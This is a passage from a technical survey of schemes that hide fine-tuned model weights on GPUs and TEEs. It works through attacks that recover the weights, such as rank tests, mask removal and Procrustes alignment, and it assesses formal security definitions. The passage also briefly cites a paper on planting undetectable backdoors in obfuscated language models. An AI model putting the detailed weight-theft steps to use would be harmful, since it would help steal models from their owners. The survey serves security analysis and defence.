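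For BERT-Base, Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with 80 random columns from each view. On average, the two sets share about eight private columns. The test can detect the overlap if they share more than four, which happens about 94 percent of the time. The attacker then swaps columns in one set, one at a time, and keeps each swap that lowers the rank, until both sets come from the same 80 private columns.

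To pair the columns within the sets, the attacker removes one column from each side. If the two belong together, the remaining 79 on each side still match completely. To pair the rest of the matrix's columns, the attacker adds one new column from each view. The rank rises by one if the two belong together and by two if they don't. With 768 columns, this step takes at most about 240,000 rank tests per matrix.

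### Removing the masks and restoring the order

With four views in the same column order, the attacker looks for the masks by taking two small, separate blocks of columns from views 1 and 2. Each block spans its own private columns and all the mask directions of both views. The blocks share no private columns, so the directions common to both spans are the mask directions. The attacker repeats this with views 3 and 4 to get a second set of mask directions.

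The attacker now takes one column as it appears in view 1, y₁, and in view 3, y₃. Both contain the same private column, but with different scales and masks, so

y₁ = γy₃ + M₁₂α + M₃₄β

Here M₁₂ and M₃₄ hold the mask directions of the two pairs of views. The unknowns are the relative scale γ and the amounts α and β of each mask direction. With rank-2 masks, there are nine unknowns and, in BERT-Base, 768 equations. M₁₂α is the part of y₁ that came from the mask, and subtracting it leaves the private column multiplied by an unknown scale. (The sparse mask is still there too.)

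So far, the attacker has used no base model and no task data. The attacker now uses the public base model to recover the original order by matching directions, and to estimate each column's length. The attacker then finds the sparse entries as with NNSplitter, replaces them with public values, and trains the model on a little task data.

Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of the attack in three runs on BERT-Base with all four operations combined. The attack matched 100 percent of the columns between views and restored 100 percent to their original order. The recovered low-rank masks were 99.97 percent similar to the true ones. The attack found 99.22 percent of the sparse entries, and 99.36 percent of the entries it flagged were masked. These checks matter because the training at the end could have produced a good final score even if earlier stages had failed.

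### The surrogates

The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in percent on five of the ten combinations of model and task, and the average over all ten.

| Model and task | Black-box | NNSplitter | LoRO | ArrowCloak | All four operations | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44 | 90.28 | 90.36 | 89.82 | 90.62 | 90.44 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20 | 93.16 | 93.16 | 92.58 | 93.36 | 93.16 |
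| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41 | 83.79 | 84.77 | 83.40 | 83.40 | 84.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36 | 89.26 | 89.26 | 88.48 | 89.28 | 91.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53 | 96.48 | 96.88 | 96.09 | 94.86 | 96.68 |
| Average of all ten | 62.51 | 90.54 | 90.63 | 90.33 | 89.97 | 91.11 |

On average, the surrogates were 1.45 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 times for the stolen model itself. Zhou and colleagues also attacked TSQP and TransLinkGuard, with similar results. None of the 60 surrogates fell more than 3 percentage points below the white-box result, which was within the team's five-point margin for success.

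ArrowCloak largely stopped direct matching in its designers' tests. But Collapse first removes the shared direction v, and matching then works as well as it did against simple shuffling.

Zhou and colleagues ran each accuracy test with a single random seed, so small differences between schemes mean little, and some surrogates scored higher than the stolen model. A weak baseline also inflates the ratios, as in the ArrowMatch tests (Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 51.17 percent on SST-2). The small gap between the surrogates and the white-box result is therefore better evidence than the ratios.

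The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models have wider matrices, which need more rank tests, but the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of columns. The team also tested each scheme's matrix transformation without the scheme's other protections, such as TransLinkGuard's masks on activations.

### Would different keys help?

In the experiments, the sparse mask stayed the same in every view. Zhou and colleagues argue that changing it too wouldn't stop the attack, but they give no results for this case. They propose repeating each rank test on small random selections of rows. Selections without sparse entries give the normal rank and the others usually give a higher one, so the attacker takes the lowest rank that appears consistently.

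Whether this works probably depends on how many entries the owner masks. A test with 80 columns from each view needs about 160 rows, which makes 25,600 entries. If the owner masks 0.002 percent of entries, as NNSplitter does, a selection of this size has about a 60 percent chance of containing no masked entries. If the owner masks 1 percent, as Magnitude does, the selection contains about 256 masked entries on average. The attacker would then practically never find a selection without any, and would need another way to make the first match.

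An owner could also stop changing the keys. Zhou and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions, changing keys more often can weaken a scheme. With only one view, an attacker has nothing to compare in Collapse's first two stages. But a low-rank mask large enough to hide the columns' directions may also be large enough to find in a single view.

In ArrowCloak, the released columns had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with their originals, so the added multiple of v was probably several times as long as the private part of the column. An attacker should then be able to find v from a singular value decomposition of the released matrix, without a second view. The attacker could remove that direction from both the released and the public columns and match what was left. Adding smaller multiples of v would make it harder to find, but would leave the columns closer to their original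 directions. Neither the ArrowCloak paper nor Zhou and colleagues report a test of this attack.

Raising the rank of the mask would make the rank tests harder, but it would also remove much of the saving in computation. Collapse assumes that the attacker knows the rank from the published design and that the mask directions are independent of the columns in each test. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the largest useful test takes 384 columns from each view. Two random sets of that size share about 192 private columns, and the test can detect this overlap only if the masks' rank is below about 96. Correcting for a rank-96 mask takes about 147,000 multiplications per token, a quarter of what the TEE would need to compute the layer alone. Even then, this would block only the random search for a first match, and an attacker might find one with the public base model instead.

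## Mixing neurons together or withholding part of the weights

Collapse works because every column on the GPU contains only one private column, plus masks that an attacker can remove. An owner can change this by mixing several private columns into each released one, or by withholding some of the weights.

### One released column, two private ones

The three-column example from ArrowMatch shows what mixing does. The public columns were (2, 1, 2), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −2), and fine-tuning turned the first two into the private columns (2.1, 1, 1.9) and (−2, 2.1, 0.9). Suppose the owner releases the sum of these two private columns, and also twice the first minus the second. The attacker compares the results with the public columns:

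| Released column | Base column 1 | Base column 2 | Base column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 3.1, 2.8) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| (6.2, −0.1, 2.9) | 0.88 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

ArrowMatch matches each released column to a single base column, so it would assign both to base column 1. Rescaling either one wouldn't produce a private column.

The TEE has to separate the two outputs before the activation. For the input (1, 0, 1), the GPU returns 2.9 and 9.1. The TEE adds them and divides by 3 to get the first private output, 4, then subtracts that from 2.9 to get the second, −1.1. ReLU should turn −1.1 into 0, but the GPU's two numbers are both positive, so applying ReLU to them would change nothing. A mixing scheme must therefore return each layer's output to the TEE before the activation, or encode the values so that the GPU can apply the activation to them separately.

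An attacker who expects mixing can instead use the public columns to estimate the mixture. Here the public columns are perpendicular and have length 3, so the attacker can divide a released column's dot product with each one by 9 to find how much of it the released column contains. For the first released column, these shares are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.08, close to the true shares of 1, 1 and 0. For the second, they are 2.01, −1.08 and 0.02. The attacker sets the small shares to zero, undoes the estimated mixture and gets (2.03, 1.07, 1.93) for the first private column. The true column is (2.1, 1, 1.9).

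The error arises because the attacker can't distinguish mixing from fine-tuning changes that lie in the plane of the two public columns. In three dimensions, this hides a large part of the fine-tuning changes. In BERT-Base, it would hide only 2 of 768 dimensions, so the attacker would recover nearly all of the private changes.

The same calculation would be useless if every released column combined all the private ones in arbitrary proportions. When the public matrix is square and invertible, some mixture of its columns always matches the released columns exactly, so the attacker would only get the public model back. Mixing in pairs leaks more because the attacker has 768 equations for only two unknown shares in each released column.

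### GroupCover

GroupCover mixes weight vectors within groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *GroupCover*) designed it after recovering about 97 percent of a secret model from earlier obfuscation schemes, a weakness they attribute to fragile randomness. They report that GroupCover adds 19 percent overhead compared with an unprotected model, barely reduces accuracy and comes close to black-box protection in their experiments.

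Such mixing turns the weight matrix W into the released matrix WM, where M is block-diagonal with one small block per group of columns. Undoing the mixing takes b multiplications per output for groups of b columns. With groups of eight and 4,096 outputs, this is 32,768 multiplications per token, the same as for a rank-4 mask.

Zhou and colleagues point out that GroupCover forms its groups by the distances between weight vectors, not at random. An attacker could apply the same rule to the public model. Short fine-tuning runs turned columns by only about 2 degrees, so most groups would probably be the same. The attacker could then estimate each group's block from the public columns.

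Random groups would be better, but an attacker might still detect them. If a released column mixed eight nearly perpendicular private columns of equal length in equal shares, its cosine with each of their public counterparts would be about 0.35. The closest wrong match in the ArrowMatch measurements had an average cosine of only 0.20.

GroupCover also uses masks, according to Zheng and colleagues, which could make this attack harder. Zheng and colleagues, whose own ConvShatter competes with GroupCover, describe its overhead as high, whereas GroupCover's designers report 19 percent.

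### Mixing rows as well as columns

Zhou and colleagues use mixing matrices of the form

M = P₁D₁ + P₂D₂

where P₁ and P₂ are permutations and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal. In the example above, M has the rows (1, 2) and (1, −1). The 1 and −1 on the diagonal form one term, and the 2 and 1 off the diagonal form the other. Mixing in separate pairs keeps the inverse sparse too, because it only has to combine the same pairs.

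Their extended scheme mixes the inputs too. The TEE sends the GPU XM_X instead of X, and the GPU holds

M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W

where L and S are the familiar low-rank and sparse masks. M_X cancels in the multiplication, so the GPU returns X(W + L + S)M_W. The TEE undoes M_W and subtracts the masks' effect. With pairwise mixing, each released number can combine four private weights, from two rows and two columns. The entries no longer line up with those of the public matrix, so an attacker can't simply compare columns.

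Zhou and colleagues prove that this formula covers every lightweight stack of the old and new operations. As with their earlier formula, the proof doesn't show that the weights are safe. Their BERT-Base prototype ran about as fast as ArrowCloak, taking 903 milliseconds instead of 923 for one attention block and one feed-forward block. Preparing the obfuscated data took about twice as long, 139 milliseconds instead of 67, but transfers and corrections were slightly faster.

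They then ran Collapse on the extended scheme. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in percent and the ratio to the black-box baseline.

| Model and task | Black-box | Extended scheme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44 | 53.40 | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80 | 35.86 | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20 | 59.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41 | 66.99 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11 | 70.75 | 1.14 |
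| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17 | 66.94 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36 | 74.74 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58 | 67.48 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53 | 63.96 | 0.92 |

The ratios average 1.00, against 1.46 for the best earlier defence. But a ratio below 1 only means that the attacker would have done better to ignore the obfuscated weights. An attacker who kept the better of the two surrogates for each task would average 1.06 times the baseline. Most of the extra 0.06 comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose SST-2 baseline was close to guessing.

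The larger problem is that Collapse looks for single columns, which the extended scheme was designed to remove. Zhou and colleagues say that they did not adapt the attack. They claim no formal guarantee and leave attacks on M_X and M_W to future work.

One such attack might start with the inputs. The GPU receives XM_X, and the attacker can estimate X by running the same text through the public base model. Each column of XM_X combines only two columns of X, so a prompt of several hundred tokens gives several hundred equations for two unknown shares. Once the attacker knows M_X, they can undo the row mixing, which leaves only the column mixing and the masks. They could then use the weights recovered from one layer to calculate the next layer's inputs more accurately.

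This might fail if fine-tuning changes the activations too much, or if the attacker can't remove the masks. The estimate of X should be best in the first layers, where fine-tuning has probably changed X the least.

### Repeated mixing and SLIM

Repeating the four older operations achieves nothing new, but repeated mixing makes the mixture denser. If the owner mixes columns in pairs, shuffles them and mixes the new pairs, each released column can contain four private ones. After 12 rounds it can contain all 4,096. Undoing one round takes two multiplications per output, so undoing 12 takes about 98,000 per token, or 0.6 percent of the 16.8 million needed to compute XW. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by limiting the number of rounds.

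Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, presented at ICML 2026, follow a similar approach. They combine successive random permutations with mixing by block-diagonal Householder matrices. A Householder matrix has the form

H = I − 2hhᵀ/(hᵀh)

where h is a column of secret numbers. If h is (1, 2), H turns the outputs (3, 9) into (−5.4, −7.8), and applying H again restores (3, 9). The TEE doesn't have to calculate an inverse or multiply by a full block. It computes one dot product with h and subtracts a multiple of h, which takes about two multiplications per output however large the block is.

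SLIM lets the transformed values pass through several consecutive layers before they return to the TEE, and reports speeds up to 13.80 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes. Householder matrices preserve lengths, so mixing with them commutes with RMSNorm once the gains have moved into the next matrices. It does not commute with an MLP's activation, so the TEE still has to undo the mixture there or use another encoding.

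Wang and colleagues also claim robust security guarantees. But if Householder matrices and permutations are the only changes to the weights, part of the structure stays readable, because mixing the columns of W this way preserves every inner product between its rows. An attacker with a public base model could use orthogonal Procrustes, a standard calculation, to find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the released matrix with the public one. The result would miss some of the fine-tuning, because the calculation would treat part of it as rotation. It is an open question how good a surrogate this would give.

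### Amulet and the activation on the GPU

The schemes above need the TEE at many points in the network. Amulet needs it only twice per inference, to disguise the input and to restore the output. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use dense random mixing on both sides of each matrix. The GPU holds

Q⁻¹WS

and multiplies PXQ by it to get PXWS, where P, Q and S are secret. The next linear layer's matrix starts with S⁻¹, so the mixture passes from layer to layer without the TEE.

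At an activation, the GPU multiplies the mixed hidden values by matrices that the TEE has prepared for this one inference. This removes the mixing, replaces each hidden value with several scaled copies, and shuffles the copies. For instance, with the scaling factors 0.5 and 2, the hidden values −2 and 3 might become (6, −4, 1.5, −1). ReLU turns this list into (6, 0, 1.5, 0). Because the factors are positive, ReLU zeroes only the copies of negative values and leaves the rest unchanged. Further multiplications on the GPU then restore the mixed form.

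Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel SGX processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super GPU. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. Preparation takes extra time, which for GPT-2-small was 4.5 seconds before the first inference and 0.72 seconds before each later one. A device can prepare while idle, but a chatbot that generates one token per inference would soon use up what the device had prepared. The extra matrices roughly tripled the size of ResNet-152, an image model, from 223 to 677 MB.

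Of the schemes here, Amulet makes the most ambitious security claim. Mao and colleagues state theorems saying that what the device's owner sees has zero mutual information with the weights, which means that seeing it tells them nothing about W. The proof argues that for any released matrix and any candidate W, there are secret matrices that connect the two. (It ignores rank, which the mixing can't change.)

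This shows that many candidates are possible, but not that they are equally likely. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight w, and the owner draws q and s between −1 and 1 and releases ws/q. A released value of 100 is then a hundred times more likely if w is 100 than if w is 1. The theorems assume uniformly sampled invertible matrices, but there is no uniform probability distribution over all invertible real matrices.

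The activation step leaks more. The scaled copies keep their signs, so the attacker can count how many hidden units are on, whatever their order. According to the theorem for nonlinear layers, the attacker gets zero information about the hidden values, but they can calculate these copies from what the theorem lists as visible to them.

With ReLU, the attacker could exploit this in the first layer by gradually changing the input until the count changes, which means a unit has just switched on or off. If the input has d numbers, d such points in general position for the same unit give the direction of its incoming weights and the matching bias. This is easier than measuring tiny changes in the output's slope, as the earlier query attacks did.

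GELU doesn't allow rescaling, so one copy of each hidden value has a factor of exactly 1. The GPU therefore holds the true hidden values, shuffled among other copies.

The GPU also computes every head's attention scores, which are products of queries and keys, with only the order of the tokens shuffled. A model like GPT-2 also uses a mask that prevents each token from attending to later ones, which the paper's formulas omit. If the GPU applied this mask to the shuffled tokens, the mask would reveal their order, because the first token can attend to one position, the second to two, and so on. An attacker who knew a block's input could then set up linear equations for the product of the block's query and key matrices.

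Mao and colleagues didn't run a model-stealing attack on Amulet. Besides the theorems, they show that the obfuscated weights have different statistics from the originals. That comparison doesn't cover the values that appear on the GPU during inference.

### How much to withhold

An attacker who lacks some of the weights can copy them from a public model or train replacements. The number of hidden weights alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the model is protected against theft.

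DarkneTZ, for example, withholds the final classification layer. In a BERT-Base model with three possible answers, that layer has 2,304 weights. An attacker with one percent of the MNLI training data has about 3,900 labelled examples, and the rest of the fine-tuned model already produces useful features, so the attacker can easily train a replacement layer.

Zhang and colleagues, who built TEESlice, found that other partition schemes protected models about as badly as Magnitude, with surrogates at least 3.76 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. They also ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in the private training data. Under the partition schemes, these attacks were 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as when the TEE held the whole model, compared with 1.36 times with no protection.

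Their results for image networks showed that no single amount of withholding suits every model. To find the right setting, an owner would have to train surrogates against many settings, then repeat the search for the next model. In *Obfuscation for Deep Neural Networks against Model Extraction*, Sun, Bonde and colleagues (2025) also describe systematic security analysis of split models as an unsolved problem.

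### Withholding the largest components

SLIP, by Refael and colleagues, decides what to withhold by using singular values. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how strongly each part can affect the output. The owner keeps the first k parts on a secure machine and puts the rest on the exposed one.

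For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. The larger part has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the smaller part has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 2), the secure machine computes (6, 6), the exposed machine computes (−1, 1), and their sum is (5, 7), the correct output. With an n × n matrix, the secure machine needs 2nk multiplications per token, the same as for a rank-k mask.

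Subtracting the largest parts of W means adding a matrix of rank k, so the exposed matrix is W with a low-rank mask. Unlike a random mask, this one has directions that an attacker can find from the exposed matrix. The exposed rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) turn the input (1, 1) into zero, so the attacker knows that the missing part lies along (1, 1) and lacks only a single number, its strength.

When a square, invertible matrix is split in this plain way, withholding k parts leaves only k² unknown numbers. With k = 100 and n = 4,096, the secure machine stores about 819,000 numbers, but an attacker who knows the exposed matrix's zero directions has to find only 10,000. They could estimate those by measuring the public base model's matrix along the same directions. Storing the exposed matrix in 16 bits would blur the zero directions, but the public model's largest parts should point in roughly the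 same directions. An owner could hide the directions better by also adding a random low-rank mask, though this would give the secure machine more work.

A split like this also has to hide the activations. If an attacker could read both a layer's input and its corrected output on the exposed machine, they could subtract the exposed weights' contribution and fit the missing weights by linear regression.

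Communication also slows inference. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with about four successive groups of matrix multiplications, so protecting all of them would take about 128 exchanges with the secure machine per token. If that machine were a server with a 20-millisecond round trip, the waiting alone would take about 2.6 seconds per token. A TEE on the same device would respond much faster.

### TEESlice

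TEESlice trains small private slices to run in the TEE and leaves the backbone, the public model on the GPU, unchanged. Training starts with slices large enough to reach good accuracy, then removes as many as it can while keeping the loss in accuracy within a set limit.

The attacker could have downloaded every weight on the GPU anyway. This is a better argument for security than a failed attack, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker tried. The argument still requires the TEE to hide the values that pass between the slices and the backbone, because a slice is small enough to imitate easily if the attacker can read its inputs and outputs. TEESlice therefore encrypts the features that it sends to the GPU. An implementation that reused a small set of masks for this encryption would have the same weakness as the ten-mask design.

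An earlier scheme, eNNclave, also left public layers on the GPU and trained only a few private ones, but Zhang and colleagues say it lowers accuracy significantly. They report that TEESlice loses no accuracy, is as secure as keeping the whole model in the TEE, and has less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partition schemes. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also design the scheme to defend against attackers who have pre-trained models.

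The accuracies that Mao and colleagues list, in percent, are more mixed:

| Model | CIFAR-10, unprotected | CIFAR-10, TEESlice | CIFAR-100, unprotected | CIFAR-100, TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.18 | 84.72 | 55.63 | 60.11 |
| VGG16 | 90.14 | 91.50 | 72.50 | 72.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.27 | 93.45 | 74.68 | 71.53 |

TEESlice did better than the unprotected AlexNet and VGG16 but lost 1.8 and 3.2 points on ResNet-18. An owner could reasonably accept either result, but should measure the effect on their own model.

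The main drawback is retraining. An owner who has already fine-tuned all the weights has to start again from the public model, and one who trained from scratch has no public backbone to put on the GPU.

LoRA is a natural way to split a language model like this, because its low-rank addition ABᵀ is already separate from the public matrix. The GPU could multiply by the public matrix while the TEE computes (XA)Bᵀ and adds it to the result. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the TEE's part takes about 66,000 multiplications per token, or 0.4 percent of those in the full product. Fresh masks for the activations would probably take far more work.

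Even with every private weight in the TEE, an attacker can train a surrogate on the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues assume these answers are labels without confidence scores, and all 24 popular Android apps they checked worked this way. A language model returns passages of text, which give an attacker much more to learn from with each query.

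## What a security claim would have to prove

Most designers have called a scheme secure because the attacks they tried on it failed. Cryptographers instead define what the attacker gets and what counts as success, then try to prove that no efficient attacker succeeds more than a negligible fraction of the time. Yang and colleagues wrote three definitions of this kind for released weights. These definitions work better for showing that a scheme is broken than that it is safe.

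### Three games

Yang and colleagues describe a release scheme as five algorithms. Train turns a dataset D into weights W, and Run computes the original model's answer to an input x. KGen makes a public key pk and a secret key sk, Release turns W into the released weights W′, and Run′ computes answers from W′ and pk. The scheme is correct if

Same(Run(W, x), Run′(pk, W′, x))

always holds, where Same means that the distance between two things is below a chosen threshold. For weights, their example is the matrix norm ‖W₁ − W₂‖ with a threshold of 0.001.

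Each security definition is a game between an owner and an attacker:

| Game | Attacker receives | Attacker returns | Attacker wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | pk, W′ | weights W* | Same(W*, W) |
| Efficient inference | pk, W′, x | an answer y*, using less computation than Run′ | Same(y*, y′), where y′ = Run′(pk, W′, x) |
| Indistinguishability | pk, W₀, W₁, W′ | a guess, 0 or 1 | the guess equals b |

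In the indistinguishability game, the owner trains two models on the same data and gets different weights, W₀ and W₁. The owner flips a coin b and releases W_b, and the attacker has to work out which model the release came from.

In the weight-recovery and efficient-inference games, the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning. In the indistinguishability game, where random guessing wins half the time, the advantage is 2·|Pr[win] − ½|. A scheme is secure in a game if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage.

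Yang and colleagues prove that security in either of the other games implies security against weight recovery. Both proofs show that an attacker who can recover the weights can also win the other game. In the efficient inference game, the attacker recovers W and computes Run(W, x), which matches y′ because the scheme is correct. This proof works only if recovery plus one normal run takes much less computation than one slow run.

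In the indistinguishability test, the attacker runs the recovery attack and answers 0 if the recovered weights match W₀, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the attack works 30 percent of the time. When the release came from W₀, the answer is right 30 percent of the time. When it came from W₁, the answer is almost always right, because even a failed attack would hardly ever produce W₀. The attacker therefore wins about 65 percent of the time, an advantage of about 0.3.

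The published proof shows only that the new attacker wins whenever the old one does, which isn't quite enough because guessing already wins half the time. It also assumes that W* can't match both candidates. If W₀ and W₁ were 0.0015 apart, weights halfway between them would count as the Same as both. Requiring the candidates to be more than twice the threshold apart would fix this, and independently trained models would almost certainly meet that condition.

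### A shuffled copy counts as secure

Matrix distance is a poor test of whether a thief has the model. The earlier two-unit block has incoming weights in the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). If a thief has the same block with the units swapped, the two matrices are about 6.3 apart, thousands of times the threshold. The thief loses the weight-recovery game, even though both blocks give 35 for the input (1, 2).

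An owner could exploit this to get a security proof for a useless scheme. Suppose the owner trains a model from random starting values and releases it with the hidden units in a random order. If the training method treats all units alike, every original order is equally likely given the release. For a layer with 14,336 sufficiently different units, even an attacker with unlimited computing power has a 1 in 14,336! chance of finding the right order, where 14,336! has more than 53,000 digits. The scheme is secure against weight recovery, but anyone can still run the released model at full speed and fine-tune it.

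Comparing what the two models compute would not fix the definition by itself. The attacker could hand back W′ unchanged, because a correct release already computes the right function. A better test would require weights in the original format and measure

min ‖W* − g(W)‖

over every reordering and rescaling g that leaves the function unchanged. The shuffled release would then fail immediately, while an attacker against TaylorMLP would still have to do some work.

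Yang and colleagues acknowledge that security against weight recovery is too weak to be useful in practice, and use the game to show that a scheme is blatantly insecure. Their experiments apply another test, which counts individual weights within 1 percent of the original. If every entry in one of Llama-2-7B's second MLP matrices were off by 1 percent, the total distance would be about 0.7 for weights of typical size 0.01, well above the example threshold. A thief wouldn't mind such small errors, so a definition needs a tolerance based on how well the recovered model works.

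### Every useful release loses the indistinguishability game

Yang and colleagues based the indistinguishability game on semantic security, a standard requirement for encryption. An encrypted message doesn't have to be usable without the key, so it can look the same whatever it contains. But a released model has to give the right answers without any secret, and those answers can identify it.

The attacker in this game receives both candidates in full. The attacker also has W′ and the public key, which are all Run′ needs, so they can run all three models on the same input and see which candidate's output matches the release's. Suppose W₀ is the two-unit block and W₁ is the same block with the second outgoing weight changed from 5 to 6. For the input (1, 2), W₀ gives 35 and W₁ gives 38. If the release gives 35, it came from W₀.

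The game requires the candidates to have different weights but doesn't require them to behave the same way. Two separately trained language models will almost always give measurably different probabilities for some next word, so a correct standalone release can't be secure in this game if the attacker has time to run each model once. The proof that indistinguishability implies security against weight recovery is valid, but no such scheme achieves indistinguishability.

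Yang and colleagues limit the attacker's computation to some budget t, and an owner could set t below the computation needed for one slow run. TaylorMLP would still fail, because it publishes the attention layers and V unchanged. The attacker would only have to compare one of those weights with its counterparts in W₀ and W₁.

### When recovering the weights saves time

Yang and colleagues conclude from their attack on TaylorMLP that the scheme also fails the efficient-inference game, but their timings don't establish this for a short answer. Recovering the weights of Llama-2-7B took 319 seconds, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 0.324 seconds per token for an order-8 release of Llama-3-8B and 0.031 for the original. An attacker who wants one token would take about 980 times as long to recover the weights as to run the release.

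| Tokens generated | Order-8 release | Recovery, then original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 s | 319 s |
| 1,100 | 356 s | 353 s |
| 10,000 | 54 min | 10 min |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 days | 8.7 hours |

These figures combine different models and hardware. The recovery ran on a desktop processor without a GPU, while the token times almost certainly come from a GPU. On the same desktop processor, the slow release would take longer per token, so recovery would make up for the time it took after fewer tokens.

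A better definition would let the attacker study the release before seeing any inputs, and would measure the attacker's work over many answers. TaylorMLP would clearly fail that definition, because an attacker has to recover the weights only once.

TaylorMLP also fails the existing game for a single token, even if nobody recovers W. Evaluating one polynomial per hidden unit replaces nine matrix multiplications with one, which is enough to show that the scheme is insecure in this game.

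The game is also too easy for an attacker to win. An attacker whose answers take 1 percent less computation than Run′ wins, so a scheme could count as insecure only because the owner's code is inefficient. A useful claim would include a margin, such as "nobody can run this release more than twice as fast." Proving it would require a lower bound on the computation needed to evaluate a particular neural network, and mathematicians have few methods for proving such bounds.

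### What cryptographic obfuscation can promise

Cryptographers have studied the same problem for computer programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) describes an obfuscator as a compiler whose output does the same thing as the original program but is unintelligible. Its strongest definition requires the obfuscated program to be a virtual black box, which means that anything someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute by submitting inputs and reading outputs.

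Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The core of their proof uses two programs, P and T. P returns a secret value β when its input is a secret 128-bit number α, and returns 0 otherwise. T takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only query P and T will see only zeros unless they guess α or β. But someone with a working copy of P, however scrambled, can give that copy to T and get a 1. This shows them that P does not always return 0, which queries alone would practically never reveal. The full proof combines P and T into one program and works around the fact that a circuit can't take an input larger than itself.

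Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the result extends to constant-depth threshold circuits, which are neural networks whose units output 1 when a weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Therefore, no method can turn every neural network into a virtual black box. But Barak and colleagues constructed their counterexamples specifically for their proof, and their theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular trained language model this well.

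Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that avoids this impossibility. It changes the game Yang and colleagues proposed by requiring the two candidates to have the same size and give the same output for every input, so the attacker can no longer tell them apart by running them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to build such an obfuscator for general circuits that is secure if several established mathematical problems are hard.

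This guarantee doesn't necessarily hide the weights. Consider tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, where the function determines the weights up to the units' order and signs. An owner could flip each unit so that its first non-zero incoming weight is positive, then sort the units. For example,

2·tanh(3x − 1) + 5·tanh(−x + 2)

becomes

−5·tanh(x − 2) + 2·tanh(3x − 1)

Sorting turns any two such networks that compute the same function into the same released network, so no attacker can tell which one the owner started with. Sorting is therefore a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator within this family, even though it publishes every weight.

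A general-purpose obfuscator might hide more, because the candidates could include programs that look nothing like a neural network. Suppose some program Q behaves exactly like the owner's model, has the same size and conceals W. Anyone with Q could obfuscate it, and the result would be indistinguishable from the obfuscated model. If the obfuscated model revealed W, Q would therefore reveal it too. This means the obfuscated model leaks no more than the best equivalent program of the original model's size. However, if attackers can extract W through queries, every equivalent program leaks it.

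Known general-purpose obfuscators are also far too slow for the circuits a language model would require. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes over a thousand logic gates, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 10 trillion gates per token.

The theoretical paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) considers a developer who obfuscates a network before delivering it, and shows how the developer could also hide a backdoor in it. The obfuscation that protects the owner would then also keep the user from finding the backdoor. The paper adds that obfuscation does not inherently stop attacks that use only inputs and outputs, such as membership inference or model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data.

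*Secret Coordinates* (Choi) makes a narrower claim that may be easier to prove. The project uses a keyed change of coordinates to make unauthorised edits harder than authorised ones, and defines success through an edit-forgery game. It doesn't try to keep the model's function secret.

For example, turning off the first of two hidden features, h₁ and h₂, normally requires setting one number to zero. If the release stores h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ instead, the same edit needs a 2 × 2 matrix with entries of ½ and −½. Choi proves that this kind of separation exists for edits that rescale individual features in a two-layer linear model. That model has no activation between its layers, so it allows mixing that an MLP with ReLU or GELU would not.

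### The cost of imitation

Even a perfect black box gives a thief answers to copy. Distillation means training another model to reproduce those answers. For any release that users can run, and any level of quality that distillation can reach with q queries,

cost of theft ≤ q · Cost(Run′) + cost of training on q answers

Obfuscation can at most make theft this difficult. Making Run′ slower raises this limit, but it delays legitimate users equally. Yang and colleagues restrict the attacker's computation in the efficient-inference game because an attacker with more time could distil the release into a faster model.

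The 2026 experiments by Zhou and colleagues give some evidence of how far cheap imitation gets. With 1 percent of the task data, their black-box and white-box attackers reached these average accuracies, in percent, on three language tasks:

| Model | Black-box surrogate | White-box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 55.8 | 89.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.9 | 90.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.8 | 93.9 | 24.1 |

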